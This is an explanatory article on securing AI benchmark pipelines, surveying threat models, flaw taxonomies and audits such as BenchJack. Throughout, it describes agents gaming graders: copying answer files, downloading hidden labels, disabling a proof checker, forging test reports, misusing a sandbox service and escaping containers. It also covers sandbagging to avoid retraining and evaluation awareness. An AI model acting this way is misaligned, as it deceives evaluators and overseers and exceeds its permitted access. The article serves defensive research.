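# Benchmark integrity as a security problem: threat models for AI evaluation pipelines

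## What is an evaluation pipeline, and what does it mean for one to be secure?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmark scores to track progress, and companies use them to decide which model to deploy. An *evaluation pipeline* is everything between a task and its published score: the task files, the environment where the AI system works, the system itself, the component that grades the work, the collection of results and the public ranking.

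Many current benchmarks test *agents*, AI models that act through tools such as a command line or a browser over many steps. A pipeline for agents is fairly complicated software, with the weaknesses of other software. If an agent can alter the grading or obtain the answers, it may receive credit for work it has not done. Whether a pipeline resists this is a question of security, separate from the quality of the tasks.

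### One task, from setup to leaderboard

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) takes its running example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering jobs in software repositories. The example illustrates most of the parts of an evaluation pipeline. The agent has to add a step to slices in ABS, a small scripting language with an interpreter written in Go. As in Python, `"abcdef"[::2]` should then return every second letter, "ace", and a step of minus one should return a list in reverse.

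The benchmark's developers ship the task as a bundle containing instructions, an image of the starting environment, tests, and a reference solution. The *harness* is the software that sets up tasks, runs the agent, and passes its work on for grading. It uses the image to start a *sandbox*, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine. This sandbox contains the interpreter's source code and the tools to build it. It does not include the tests, because they contain the value "ace", which the agent is not meant to see. A task's expected answers and unreleased tests are its *hidden data*.

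The agent then edits the source, rebuilds the interpreter and tries out its own expressions, none of which count towards the score. In some tasks, the agent also has network access, for instance to a package repository.

When the agent stops, the harness collects what it made. For the ABS task, this is a patch, the set of changes to the source code. For other tasks, it may be an output file or the state of the whole machine. DeepSWE applies the patch in a separate environment, while Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, grades the work in the same container the agent used. This handoff determines what the agent can carry into grading.

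The *grader*, also called a verifier, scorer or evaluator, determines whether the work passes. Here it is a set of Go tests that run expressions through the modified interpreter and compare the output with the expected results. In other evaluations it may be a second language model, called a *model judge*, or a script that inspects a file.

Finally, the harness reads the verdict, sometimes from a log written by the tests, and records it. The share of tasks that the grader accepts, called the *pass rate*, goes on the leaderboard. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) also includes the release of logs, rewards and feedback in this life cycle, because these outputs can shape what agents do in later runs.

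### Why grading is the hard part

A grader can check some work just by reading it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The grader can compare those moves with the correct ones without executing anything the agent produced.

The ABS task does not allow this, because the practical way to find out whether an interpreter returns "ace" is to run it. The interpreter now contains code that the agent wrote, and through that code the agent can still act after it has stopped working. The code can report false results, change the tests around it, or interfere with the process that collects its output. If the output is compared with "ace" in the same environment, the program under test could also access the expected value.

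Houlamy and colleagues reviewed how existing harnesses handle this. Besides the two benchmarks above, they looked at Inspect AI, a general evaluation framework; the harness of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs; the Task Standard from METR, an evaluation group; and SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark.

| Harness or benchmark | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Separation from the grader |
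|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Typically the sandbox the agent worked in | The scorer itself runs outside, on the host |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The agent's container | None; the tests run there too |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Different Unix users |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | None; grading reuses the machine |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's patch | The harness reads the verdict from the test log |
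| DeepSWE v1.1 | A separate environment with the agent's patch | Any file the patch adds is present when the tests run |

In all six, the scorer's own code may be sound, but it takes its measurements in a place that the agent's code can influence. The SWE-bench harness contains a note that a patch could print passing lines, but it catches such lines only when the test command also exits with an error. This design is understandable, because running the tests and reading the log is ordinary practice in software development, where the person who writes the code usually wants to know whether it works. SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues propose, instead keeps the expected answers and the verdict outside any environment that runs the agent's code.

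### The vocabulary of security, applied to a test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry for *information security*, divides the subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

*Confidentiality* means preserving restrictions on who may see what, which in a test mostly concerns the hidden data. *Integrity* means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and NIST includes authenticity under it. For the ABS task, the tests that run must be the ones the author wrote, the tools they call must be the original tools, and the pass on the leaderboard must come from the grader, not from text the interpreter printed. *Availability*, or timely and reliable access, matters less here, except that an agent's code can crash a grader, so the designer must decide beforehand how to score a crash. A pipeline that *fails closed* counts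 a crash, a timeout or malformed output as a failure.

Confidentiality and integrity are more closely linked in a test than in most systems. Copying a bank's customer list doesn't change anyone's balance, but an agent that reads the expected answers and writes them into its program gets a false score, even though every test file is intact and the grader worked as its author intended.

The main design rule is *least privilege*, which NIST describes as restricting the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to the minimum their tasks require. The agent on the ABS task needs the source code and a compiler. It does not need the expected values, write access to the test runner, or storage shared with other runs. The modified interpreter needs only an expression to evaluate and a place to put the result. Engineers call splitting a system this way *privilege separation*. A *trust boundary*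 is where data or code crosses from a part that may be hostile into a part that others rely on, and whatever crosses it needs checking.

Security also depends on the *threat model*, which states who the adversary is, what it can do, what the defender trusts and what is out of scope. A pipeline is secure under a given threat model if the hidden data stays hidden and the published score is the one that the author's checks would give to the agent's own work. This definition does not cover whether the checks themselves are good.

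### Validity, contamination and integrity

A score can mislead for three different reasons, which people often confuse.

Poor *validity* means that the test does not measure the right thing. Suppose the ABS tests tried only strings, and only a step of two. An interpreter that handled those cases but broke on lists would pass without any tampering. Houlamy and colleagues exclude weak tests from their threat model for this reason. A grader that checks only the result cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction. They list seven dimensions of integrity. Their formal model enforces six and only records the seventh, which is whether the accepted work satisfies the intent of the task.

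*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a fictional benchmark from 2024, in which agents look for known flaws in open-source programs. By 2026 the programs' maintainers have patched most of the flaws, and detailed write-ups are public. An agent trained that year scores considerably higher because it has memorised the fixes. Even if the pipeline were perfectly secure throughout, the score would no longer mean what it meant in 2024.

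The sense of integrity that matters most for security is whether an agent earned its score honestly in a particular run. Zheng and colleagues found both honest and dishonest runs on one Terminal-Bench 3 task, which required the agent to work out which telecom records belong to the same entity. One agent built a matching procedure from the files it had. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. Both runs received the same reward. Inspecting the task could reveal that the labels were exposed, but identifying which agent had used them required evidence from each run.

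Some cases are hard to classify. NIST, in its work on cheating in agent evaluations, uses the term "solution contamination" for any case where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, including when an agent looks up a walkthrough during a run. It seems better to count that lookup under integrity, because the agent does it during the test and tighter network access can prevent it, whereas no sandbox can remove what a model already remembers. Zheng and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent on a theorem-proving task submitted a proof whose source switched off part of the proof checker. The grader ran in isolation, rebuilt the proof faithfully and accepted it. One could call this tampering or a test that never checked the right thing. Zheng and colleagues record it as a chain with one link of each kind, which is probably the fairest description.

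The distinction matters when repairing a benchmark. Better tests improve validity and new tasks reduce contamination, but neither prevents the benchmark from accepting a forged report.

### Goodhart's law, reward tampering and competition graders

The general worry is older than AI agents. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in an article on monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea, now known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Cheating can make a measure fail in this way, but a measure can also fail without it. For example, a salesman with a quota of cars may meet it by selling them at a loss and still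 report every sale correctly.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separated this kind of pressure from interference with the measurement itself. Their subject was reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts so as to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In simplified notation, let *s* be the true state of the world, *g* the process that turns it into an observation, and *f* the reward function that the designers implemented. The agent then receives *f*(*g*(*s*)). The designers hope that it will raise this number by bringing about a state in which the task is done. It has other options:

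- It can find a state that *f* rates highly by mistake. This is gaming of a badly specified reward.
- It can change *f*, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering.
- It can change *g*, so that *f* works on false information. They call this RF-input tampering, RF being short for reward function.

In the running example, an agent in a grid world earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area. Tampering with the input is like taping pictures of diamonds to a camera lens.

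The scheme fits a benchmark closely. For the ABS task, *s* is the interpreter, *g* is the test run with its log, and *f* is the comparison with "ace". Weak tests invite gaming, an edited test file changes *f*, and a forged log changes *g*. The line between gaming and tampering is not sharp, however, since Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming. Their argument about incentives also concerns an agent that receives the reward, and so has a reason to tamper if it can and if tampering raises the reward it observes. An agent under evaluation may never see its score, so that argument applies only partly to benchmarks, though their account of how the failure occurs still applies in full. They judged that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering.

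Programming competitions had to secure automatic evaluation before capable AI agents existed, because their contestants were already capable of attacking it. According to *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (2017), automatic judging began at Stanford University in 1961, and security is the key issue in the design of such systems. A judge compiles a stranger's program, runs it on secret inputs and checks the output, which is the ABS situation with a human author. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, Forišek (2006) argued that organisers should design the whole contest system as a secure IT system, and collected attacks, many of which contestants had tried in practice. In one attack, instead of solving the problem, the submitted program left a substitute for the tool that the judge used to compare outputs. When the judge ran the substitute, it reported no differences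 and deleted itself. Twenty years later, Houlamy and colleagues describe a similar attack on a Terminal-Bench task, in which a replaced download utility causes the test setup to install a test runner that always reports success.

Mareš (2021) updated the catalogue in *Security of Grading Systems*. Since 2010, the International Olympiad in Informatics has had contestants write functions that the organisers link with their own checking code into one program, so the solution and checker share memory. The organisers gave internal functions cryptic names, disguised the input file and marked genuine output with a secret string, but some contestants still cheated successfully. Mareš regards further patching as futile because no proper boundary can exist inside a single process. He recommends checking correctness outside the sandbox after the solution has stopped.

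Mareš also calculated how much secret data can leak through honest feedback. Suppose a contest reports the memory used (1 to 256 megabytes) and the time used (up to 5 seconds) for every test case. A program can choose how much memory it uses, which encodes 8 bits. Time is noisier, but in steps of a tenth of a second it has 49 usable values, which encode another 5 bits. The total of 13 bits per test case per submission is too little to copy the test data when submissions are limited, but enough to learn the size of the inputs and other basic characteristics. Mareš proposes publishing only summary figures.

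These problems remain in teaching, where lecturers grade homework with the same kind of software. *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems* (Gast, Felix and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 systems, with malicious students as the threat model. It found that security problems could persist even where operators had followed earlier advice and isolated submissions in containers or virtual machines.

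### From question sets to agents

AI evaluators could ignore this literature while benchmarks were lists of questions. A model that takes a multiple-choice test returns text, and a script compares the text with a key. The model may have memorised the key, but it cannot open the file that holds the key or replace the script that makes the comparison. An agent, however, has tools, and as Zheng and colleagues describe it, the agent observes its environment, changes files that persist, and receives feedback before it submits, so an early action can alter something that the grader reads much later. NIST likewise notes that code execution gives an agent many new opportunities to find unintended ways through a task.

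The defences that competitions developed are also less suited to agents, because they assume a single program that the grader compiles and runs, whereas a coding agent, as Houlamy and colleagues observe, submits a modified environment. An agent need not be malicious to attack the pipeline; it may do so because that is easier than the assigned task. Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine an agent that has to find a subtle flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library, on a benchmark that runs on an average Linux system. Escaping the container may be easier than finding the flaw. They conclude that the evaluation environment must be more secure than the target under test, a standard that gets harder to meet as agents improve. NIST (2025) also warns that cheating may become a larger threat to evaluations if more capable models are better at finding new ways to cheat.

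## Who might manipulate a result, and at which points in the pipeline?

SplitBench and BenchShield both treat the agent under test as the adversary. The company that develops or submits the agent can also distort a score, as can outsiders with access to the test data, the votes behind a ranking or the software the pipeline depends on. These parties differ in motive and access, and some may want to lower the score.

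### The agent under test

The agent has the closest access to the pipeline, both while it works on the task and during grading if the grader runs its code. Manipulation by the agent usually inflates the result. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a model in a capability test can seem to have a capability because it completed a difficult task, when it actually exploited the task or its environment.

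The motive is less obvious, and there may not be one. NIST links the behaviour to reinforcement learning. If a training task has a loophole that earns a high reward, the model may learn to exploit it, and may then do the same in an evaluation. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model wanting a high place on a leaderboard.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a case of this sort. The task was to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte service log, which takes an honest agent about eight steps. In two steps, OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its workspace, noticed a folder of the grader's metadata and copied a ready-made list of answers from it. When Thaman removed the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, which often presented the shortcut as ordinary efficiency.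 A typical rationale was that checking such a folder first would be "much more efficient" than searching the raw logs. Thaman warns that reasoning traces can be unfaithful, so they cannot rule out a worse motive, although this case can be explained without one.

In the 314 runs where Zheng and colleagues confirmed reward hacking, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, after the agent had done legitimate work. Their collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited, so it is only weak evidence of what agents do when no one is trying to elicit exploits.

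NIST argues that, for measurement, a solution should be judged by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended or understood. An unearned pass is equally misleading whether or not the model meant to exploit a loophole, and it puts models that follow the instructions more closely at a disadvantage. Calling the agent an adversary therefore describes what the pipeline must withstand. A grader has to withstand both accidental and deliberate exploits, just as a program that opens files from the internet has to survive a corrupted file whether or not anybody corrupted it on purpose.

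Intent affects how much protection is enough. Removing one folder was enough to stop o3, which had taken the easiest available route. An agent that set out to defeat the grader would presumably look for another weakness. A designer who cannot tell which kind of agent will take the test should plan for one that will keep trying.

### Developers and submitters

A high score helps sell a model. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) argue that the competitive pressures and incentives behind AI products also shape the measurements meant to assess them.

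A developer has wider access than its agent. The developer decides what the model learns in training and writes the program that gives the model instructions and tools. On a public leaderboard, the submitter may also run the benchmark and upload the results, in which case it controls the machine that does the grading.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* distinguishes *reward hacking* by models from *cheating* by submitters. Reward hacking is when a model uses a loophole to complete a task without showing the capability the task was meant to measure. Cheating is when a submitter alters the benchmark to its agent's advantage or gives the agent task-specific information. A trial with reward hacking scores zero, while cheating gets the whole submission removed.

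The Terminal-Bench team reports several cases involving companies that submitted agents. OpenBlock changed the time limits when it submitted its agent OB-1, and said it had not known that this was cheating. It also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file, and later apologised publicly for doing so. QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded the test files for each task during setup, which the company described as an accidental leftover from its own testing code. These explanations may well be true, but the scores were still unusable.

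When a company designs an agent's routine and a model carries it out, it isn't always clear which of them manipulated the result. ForgeCode's agent, for example, begins by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team lists this under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, setting those trials to zero.

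In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for BenchJack, their automated auditor, which tries to get high scores without doing a benchmark's tasks. To count as reward hacking, BenchJack's exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on what a model could see and do during the run. They call it cheating if the agent program tampers with the benchmark beforehand.

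Developers have even more freedom with internal tests. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, points out that evaluation results for unreleased models are largely inaccessible outside the labs. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, outsiders could not have discovered or verified this themselves. Holz gives the labs credit for reporting it. The public also depends on the labs for favourable results, which they have more incentive to report and less incentive to check for errors.

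### Outsiders

Some outsiders affect scores without meaning to. A person who posts a walkthrough of a hacking exercise, or a copy of a benchmark with its answers, may only want to help other people, but the post still raises the scores of agents that find it. Rankings shift if some agents look for such material and others do not.

When a leaderboard ranks models by public votes, anyone who can cast many votes can raise or lower a model's rank. A supporter, a competitor or someone with a financial stake in the outcome might have a reason to do so.

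A third party could also manipulate results through software dependencies, because many pipelines fetch packages or tools while they prepare or grade a task. In the Terminal-Bench attack that replaced the download utility, the agent gained control over which test runner the grader installed. A third party who controlled the source of the download would have similar power, and could raise or lower the scores of every submission at once. None of the attacks that Houlamy and colleagues and Wang and colleagues collected involve such an outsider, so this risk is inferred from how the pipelines work.

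### When the adversary wants a low score

Developers and governments also test models for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), such evaluations are central to judging the risk from a model and often trigger safety measures. If a model *sandbags*, meaning it conceals its true capabilities in a test, evaluators may underestimate the harm it could cause.

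*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) suggests that a model that understands how an evaluation works might underplay its abilities to avoid retraining or decommissioning. A developer may also have a motive to manipulate the result, such as wanting to release a product without costly safeguards, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that bad actors might deliberately train models to defeat these tests. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can already distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, which is one ability a sandbagging model would need.

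The defences in a pipeline mostly assume that the adversary is trying to pass. They don't stop a model from deliberately doing a task badly, because it can do so without reading hidden data or forging a report, and a secure grader will correctly record the failure. Failing closed may even make things worse. Scoring a crash as a failure prevents an unearned pass on a coding benchmark, but on a test of dangerous capabilities the crash then counts as evidence that the model is safe. A sensible evaluator would treat a crashed run on such a test as missing data and repeat it.

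Overestimates of danger also matter on these tests. An agent that passes a hacking exercise by looking up the answer makes the model seem more dangerous than the run has shown.

### What the written threat models assume

Three works describe in some detail what they defend against or measure. SplitBench is a design for a secure grader. BenchShield adds checks and records to an existing evaluation framework. The Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how often models take shortcuts, so it deliberately leaves some available in an environment that Thaman built to resemble common practice.

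| | SplitBench | BenchShield | Reward Hacking Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may know or do | Knows everything about the grading except hidden data and random choices | May run any command, use the web and adapt to feedback; no stated limit on its knowledge | May use whatever it finds by exploring; the prompt does not mention evaluation or oversight |
| Trusted | Isolation technology, task authors and their checks, the framework's own components | The evaluation host, operating system, container software and BenchShield's core components | A grader outside the sandbox, and the logs of the run |
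| Excluded | Bugs in the isolation technology, misuse of permitted services, hardware side channels, weak tests, published answers | Proof that the checks capture what people intended | Network access; changes in behaviour because a model recognises a test |

SplitBench assumes the most knowledgeable attacker. Houlamy and colleagues reason that a benchmark's published material may be in the agent's training data or on a website it can reach, so keeping the grading code secret offers little protection. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. SplitBench's equivalent of the key is the hidden data and a random number that the operator picks for each run.

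Houlamy and colleagues' assumption about isolation is weaker. They trust containers and virtual machines to enforce their configured boundaries. They acknowledge that agents have escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, but expect vendors to patch such bugs. This seems optimistic for tests of very capable agents. In an OpenAI incident in July 2026, agents escaped a container through an already-public flaw in the Linux kernel.

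Even without such a flaw, it can be hard to tell where the trusted part of the pipeline begins. Zheng and colleagues describe a run on SkillsBench, a benchmark of coding skills, in which the agent had to plan city districts for the game Civilization VI. The agent had no access to the reference solution and no permission to write to the folder that held the graded output. But it found that the sandbox provider's management service accepted requests from inside the sandbox without checking who sent them, and it used the service to put its answer in the protected folder. The grader rejected the answer for other reasons, and the score was zero. Still, every benchmark that uses the same sandbox configuration has this weakness, and no benchmark author could find it by reading the task files.

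SplitBench's threat model covers this situation. It excludes bugs in the isolation technology but makes the framework responsible for configuration mistakes, including an exposed host service. BenchShield's is less clear, because it treats the evaluation host as trusted but also allows the agent to exploit mistakes in how the benchmark is run. The distinction matters in practice because somebody has to check the provider's layer, and a benchmark author may reasonably assume that the provider has done so.

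The three works differ more in how they treat weak tests. SplitBench excludes them, and BenchShield only records them. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark counts it as an exploit when an agent tailors its work to the visible checks but fails the general task. It also logs attempts to crash the grader, even though these earn no credit. The same run can therefore be an exploit in the Reward Hacking Benchmark and fall outside SplitBench's threat model, so comparing manipulation rates across studies requires checking which definition each one used.

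None of the three covers a dishonest operator. SplitBench relies on the operator to keep the random number secret, and BenchShield needs a host that reports truthfully. If a submitter runs the benchmark on its own machines, as can happen with public leaderboards, both conditions depend on the party that benefits from a high score.

### Three ways to classify the weaknesses

Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of flaw from earlier reports of reward hacking. Their classes describe what is wrong with a benchmark:

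- **V1, isolation failure:** the agent and the grader share an environment, or even a process, so the agent's changes can affect grading.
- **V2, answers shipped with the test:** the agent can reach the reference solution, either on the local disk or at a public address.
- **V3, remote code execution into the evaluator:** the grader executes or unsafely interprets data that the agent controls. This can happen even if the two run on separate machines.
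- **V4, prompt injection of a model judge:** the judge does not properly separate the agent's text from its own instructions, so the text can steer the verdict.
- **V5, weak string matching:** the scorer accepts an answer because it contains the right words, even if the answer as a whole is wrong.
- **V6, evaluation logic gaps:** the scorer checks something easier than the intended task. In MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, an error during scoring led to an empty score, which later code did not treat as a failure.
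- **V7, trusting untrusted output:** the pipeline relies on a signal that the agent could have influenced, such as a test log or a results file.
- **V8, excessive permissions:** the agent has powers that the task does not require, such as administrator rights or unrestricted internet access.

These flaws differ in severity. Wang and colleagues note that excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, and judge them by what they make possible when combined with other flaws.

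Houlamy and colleagues classify attacks instead, by the property of the evaluation that each one violates. Their six attack classes fall under four security goals:

- **G1, mutual isolation:** the agent and grader run separately, and the agent's work reaches the grader through one defined channel. *Disclosure of evaluation information* violates this goal when the agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests. *Tampering with acceptance checks* violates it when the agent changes the tests, the scoring code or the tools they use.
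- **G2, verdict integrity:** only the grader decides whether an attempt passes. In a *forged observation*, the grader believes a false report of success. *Malicious evidence* is output designed to exploit the components that read and judge it. Houlamy and colleagues found an example in their own work, where a trusted component reserved as much memory as the submission told it to, so a large enough number could have exhausted the host.
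- **G3, test case isolation:** no test case affects another. *Cross-case interference* violates this. In one Terminal-Bench task, a program has to work in both Python and C, and since the tests share an environment, the Python part can replace the compiled C part before its turn comes.
- **G4, access control:** the agent reaches only what the policy allows. *Access-policy misuse* includes visiting sites that the task does not require and using a permitted service for something else.

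The dimensions in BenchShield follow the path from a task to its score. Before grading, *observation integrity* (I1) keeps protected information from the agent, *authority integrity* (I2) keeps the agent from controlling anything that belongs to the grader, and *handoff integrity* (I3) allows the agent to submit work only as declared files or other declared objects. During grading and result collection, *reward provenance* (I4) requires the score to come from the trusted grading procedure, and *failure handling* (I5) requires the pipeline to fail closed. *Release and reset integrity* (I6) covers the logs, feedback and leftover files that might influence later runs. *Semantic adequacy* (I7) concerns whether the accepted work means what the benchmark intended. Zheng and colleagues put two failures in the same dimension only if both cross the same boundary and require the same evidence and repair.

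The three schemes map roughly onto BenchShield's life cycle as follows. The placement of the V classes draws on a translation by Zheng and colleagues, which depends on the details of each finding. The placement of SplitBench's classes is inferred from their definitions.

| Stage | BenchShield | SplitBench | BenchJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup and reset | I6 | Access-policy misuse (G4), if runs pass notes through a shared service | V1 or V8, if state from an earlier run survives |
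| Agent's work | I1, I2 | Disclosure (G1), tampering (G1), access-policy misuse (G4) | V1, V2, V8 |
| Handoff | I3 | Tampering (G1) | V1, V3, V4, V7 |
| Grading | I2, I5, I7 | Forged observations (G2), malicious evidence (G2), cross-case interference (G3) | V3, V4, V5, V6, V7 |
| Reward collection | I4, I5 | Forged observations (G2) | V7; sometimes V1, V3 or V6 |
| Release of logs and feedback | I6 | Disclosure (G1), if a log reveals hidden data | No specific class |

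### Where the classifications disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the schemes count different things. In SWE-bench, a submitted patch can contain a file that changes the reported outcome of every test. Wang and colleagues classify this mainly as misplaced trust in output (V7), but also use it to illustrate isolation failure (V1), because the agent's file and the tests run in the same process. Houlamy and colleagues classify it as a forged observation. BenchShield would probably record two links, an improper handoff (I3) and then a score from an untrusted source (I4). All these descriptions are accurate, but the number of "flaws" would differ between schemes.

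BenchJack and BenchShield disagree about permissions. BenchJack classifies unnecessary administrator rights as a flaw even if nobody has found a use for them. BenchShield counts them only if a concrete path leads from them to something protected, and it applies the same test to an environment shared by the agent and grader. Software security has a similar, older disagreement over whether to remove every unnecessary privilege or fix only the weaknesses that somebody can show to be exploitable. The stricter policy seems better before a benchmark's release, because the designer does not yet know what future agents will find.

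When Zheng and colleagues translated BenchJack's findings on three benchmarks into their own dimensions, most of the findings did not lead to any link. They wrote the translation rule themselves and were comparing a rival tool with their own, so the result is not a neutral measure of quality. It does confirm that BenchJack's output contains many warnings about conditions and fewer complete accounts of how an agent would get from a condition to a score.

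Zheng and colleagues sorted exploits by the condition that made them possible, but 43% fitted none of their categories. In about a fifth of these, the grader loaded the agent's file in a way that let the file run code. They propose a new category for this, related to handoff integrity, but BenchJack's V3 already covers it.

The schemes also differ in how they treat wrong but accepted answers. BenchJack divides them into two classes, V5 and V6, and calls for the benchmark's designer to fix both. BenchShield leaves them as a question for review under I7, and SplitBench has no attack class for them. NIST's scheme is the simplest, with only two categories, solution contamination and *grader gaming*, in which a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to do well without fulfilling the spirit of the task. These categories are enough to sort examples from a log, but an engineer can't use them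 to decide whether to move the grader, restrict the network or rewrite the tests.

BenchJack's list is probably the most convenient one for checking a benchmark before release, but explaining how a particular run obtained its score requires describing several weaknesses in sequence.

### How weaknesses combine

Zheng and colleagues found that evaluated agents can use one weakness to reach another, as attackers often do in security. They divided the runs with reward hacking into 419 exploit episodes, each a separate attempt by one causal route. In 110 of these, the agent entered through one link and obtained the outcome through another, and 106 of the 110 crossed from one integrity dimension to another. The most common route, with 24 episodes, led from control over protected state (I2) to an untrusted source for the score (I4). Another 21 episodes led from I2 to a failure that the pipeline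 counted as a pass (I5). Securing either end of such a chain helps. For example, a pipeline that fails closed is less vulnerable to an agent that has already gained unauthorized access.

In two runs from Terminal-Bench 3, the grader ran in isolation and the final score came from the genuine grading procedure, but the agent received full marks without doing the task.

#### The Lean proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Its reliability depends on a small core program, the kernel, which verifies that each proof establishes its statement. The agent had to prove a theorem by editing source files, and the harness collected its edits as a patch.

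In the run mentioned earlier, the agent submitted a patch that switched off the kernel's check, and offered as its proof an expression that did not prove the theorem. The grader rebuilt the project and accepted the submission. The mistake was letting the agent's submission include the trusted checker's configuration. The isolation held, since the agent never touched the grader's environment.

In BenchShield's terms, the agent controlled something that belonged to the grader (I2) and delivered it through the only declared handoff (I3). The grader's acceptance then no longer meant that the theorem was true (I7). The score still came from the right source, so I4 was not involved. Rebuilding from scratch is normally a good precaution because it discards anything the agent left behind, but here it reproduced the problem because the problem was in the submission.

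A benchmark maintainer could reject every patch that contains this particular setting. Zheng and colleagues argue that this would fix only one symptom, and that the benchmark needs a general boundary between the agent's work and anything that controls the check. They also noticed that the same agent had earlier tried to alter stored build files and then given up. That change never entered the patch and had no effect on the score. A reviewer who saw only that attempt might have protected the build files without blocking the setting that did affect the score.

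#### The entity-resolution task

In the other task, which used the telecom records, the agent had to sort the records into groups and submit them in one file. The grader compared the groups with its own hidden labels. One agent downloaded those labels from a public repository, while another did the work honestly. The repository also held another set of labels for a subset of stress cases.

The agent that copied the labels passed all ten tests. Isolating the grader protects its copy of the answers, but here another copy was publicly available. The agent submitted a file with the correct name, format and content through the permitted channel. The file did not record how the agent had produced it, so even a perfect comparison with the correct answers could not distinguish copying from inference. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a chain from observation (I1) to meaning (I7).

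Whether the I1 link exists depends on a human decision. The task permitted network access, and a download from a public site is not in itself suspicious. It becomes a violation once someone declares that the labels belong to the grader wherever a copy appears, as Zheng and colleagues do in their formal description of the task. Houlamy and colleagues would put the run outside their threat model, because no framework can hide answers that a benchmark has already published. The policy for the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard gives such a run a score of zero, but it works only if someone notices the download, and the submitted file contains no evidence of it.

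## How many published benchmarks can be passed without doing the tasks?

In 2026, researchers got high scores without doing the tasks on nearly every agent benchmark they attacked. They chose popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, so their results can't be used to estimate the share of all published benchmarks that can be passed this way. The benchmarks they chose do include many of the tests that leading AI companies regularly use.

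### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026, Hao Wang and four colleagues at UC Berkeley reported that they had built an agent to attack eight influential benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. Wang told Buntz that older software development methods had a system design stage, and that many agent benchmarks skip it.

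In May the same team published the paper on BenchJack, their automated auditor, which they ran on ten benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in the experiments) through three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The auditor finds the benchmark's official starting point, scoring code, task files and working environment. It notes every place where data that the agent controls reaches the grader.
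2. **Flaw scan.** It checks the benchmark against the eight flaw classes, V1 to V8, and records the location, severity and affected tasks for each flaw. Ordinary code-scanning tools help with this, but they miss many mistakes in the scoring logic.
3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, then runs and revises it.

The third stage exists because a score is easier to check than a suspected flaw. The exploit must follow the rules described earlier that separate reward hacking from cheating. Wang and colleagues also barred it from memorising or downloading answers and from relying on a mistake by the person running the test. Where a benchmark came with a working agent program, a simple script replaced the language model and sent prepared actions through that program.

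BenchJack reported 219 flaws and built a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks. Nine of the exploits achieved near-perfect scores. The exception was on AgentBench, which contains several kinds of task. The exploit there passed all 300 database tasks and none of the others.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw in a single task hardly changes the overall score, but one that affects every task makes the whole benchmark worthless against an attacker who knows about it. Isolation failures (V1) were fairly rare, but together with misplaced trust in output (V7) they enabled most of the successful exploits.

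SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, relies on a test report produced in an environment that the submission can change, and this one mistake exposes every task. The file described earlier, which changes every reported test result, survives because the harness restores only known test files before running the tests. BenchJack submitted a nine-line version of the file as its patch for all 500 tasks and passed them all without repairing anything.

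At least two of the other exploits arguably break the rules. The exploit for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, had to download public competition data to reconstruct the hidden labels. On WebArena, a test of website navigation, the script that stood in for the agent also answered the questions meant for the model judge. A real agent would not normally control the judge, so it might not pass all 812 tasks as the script did.

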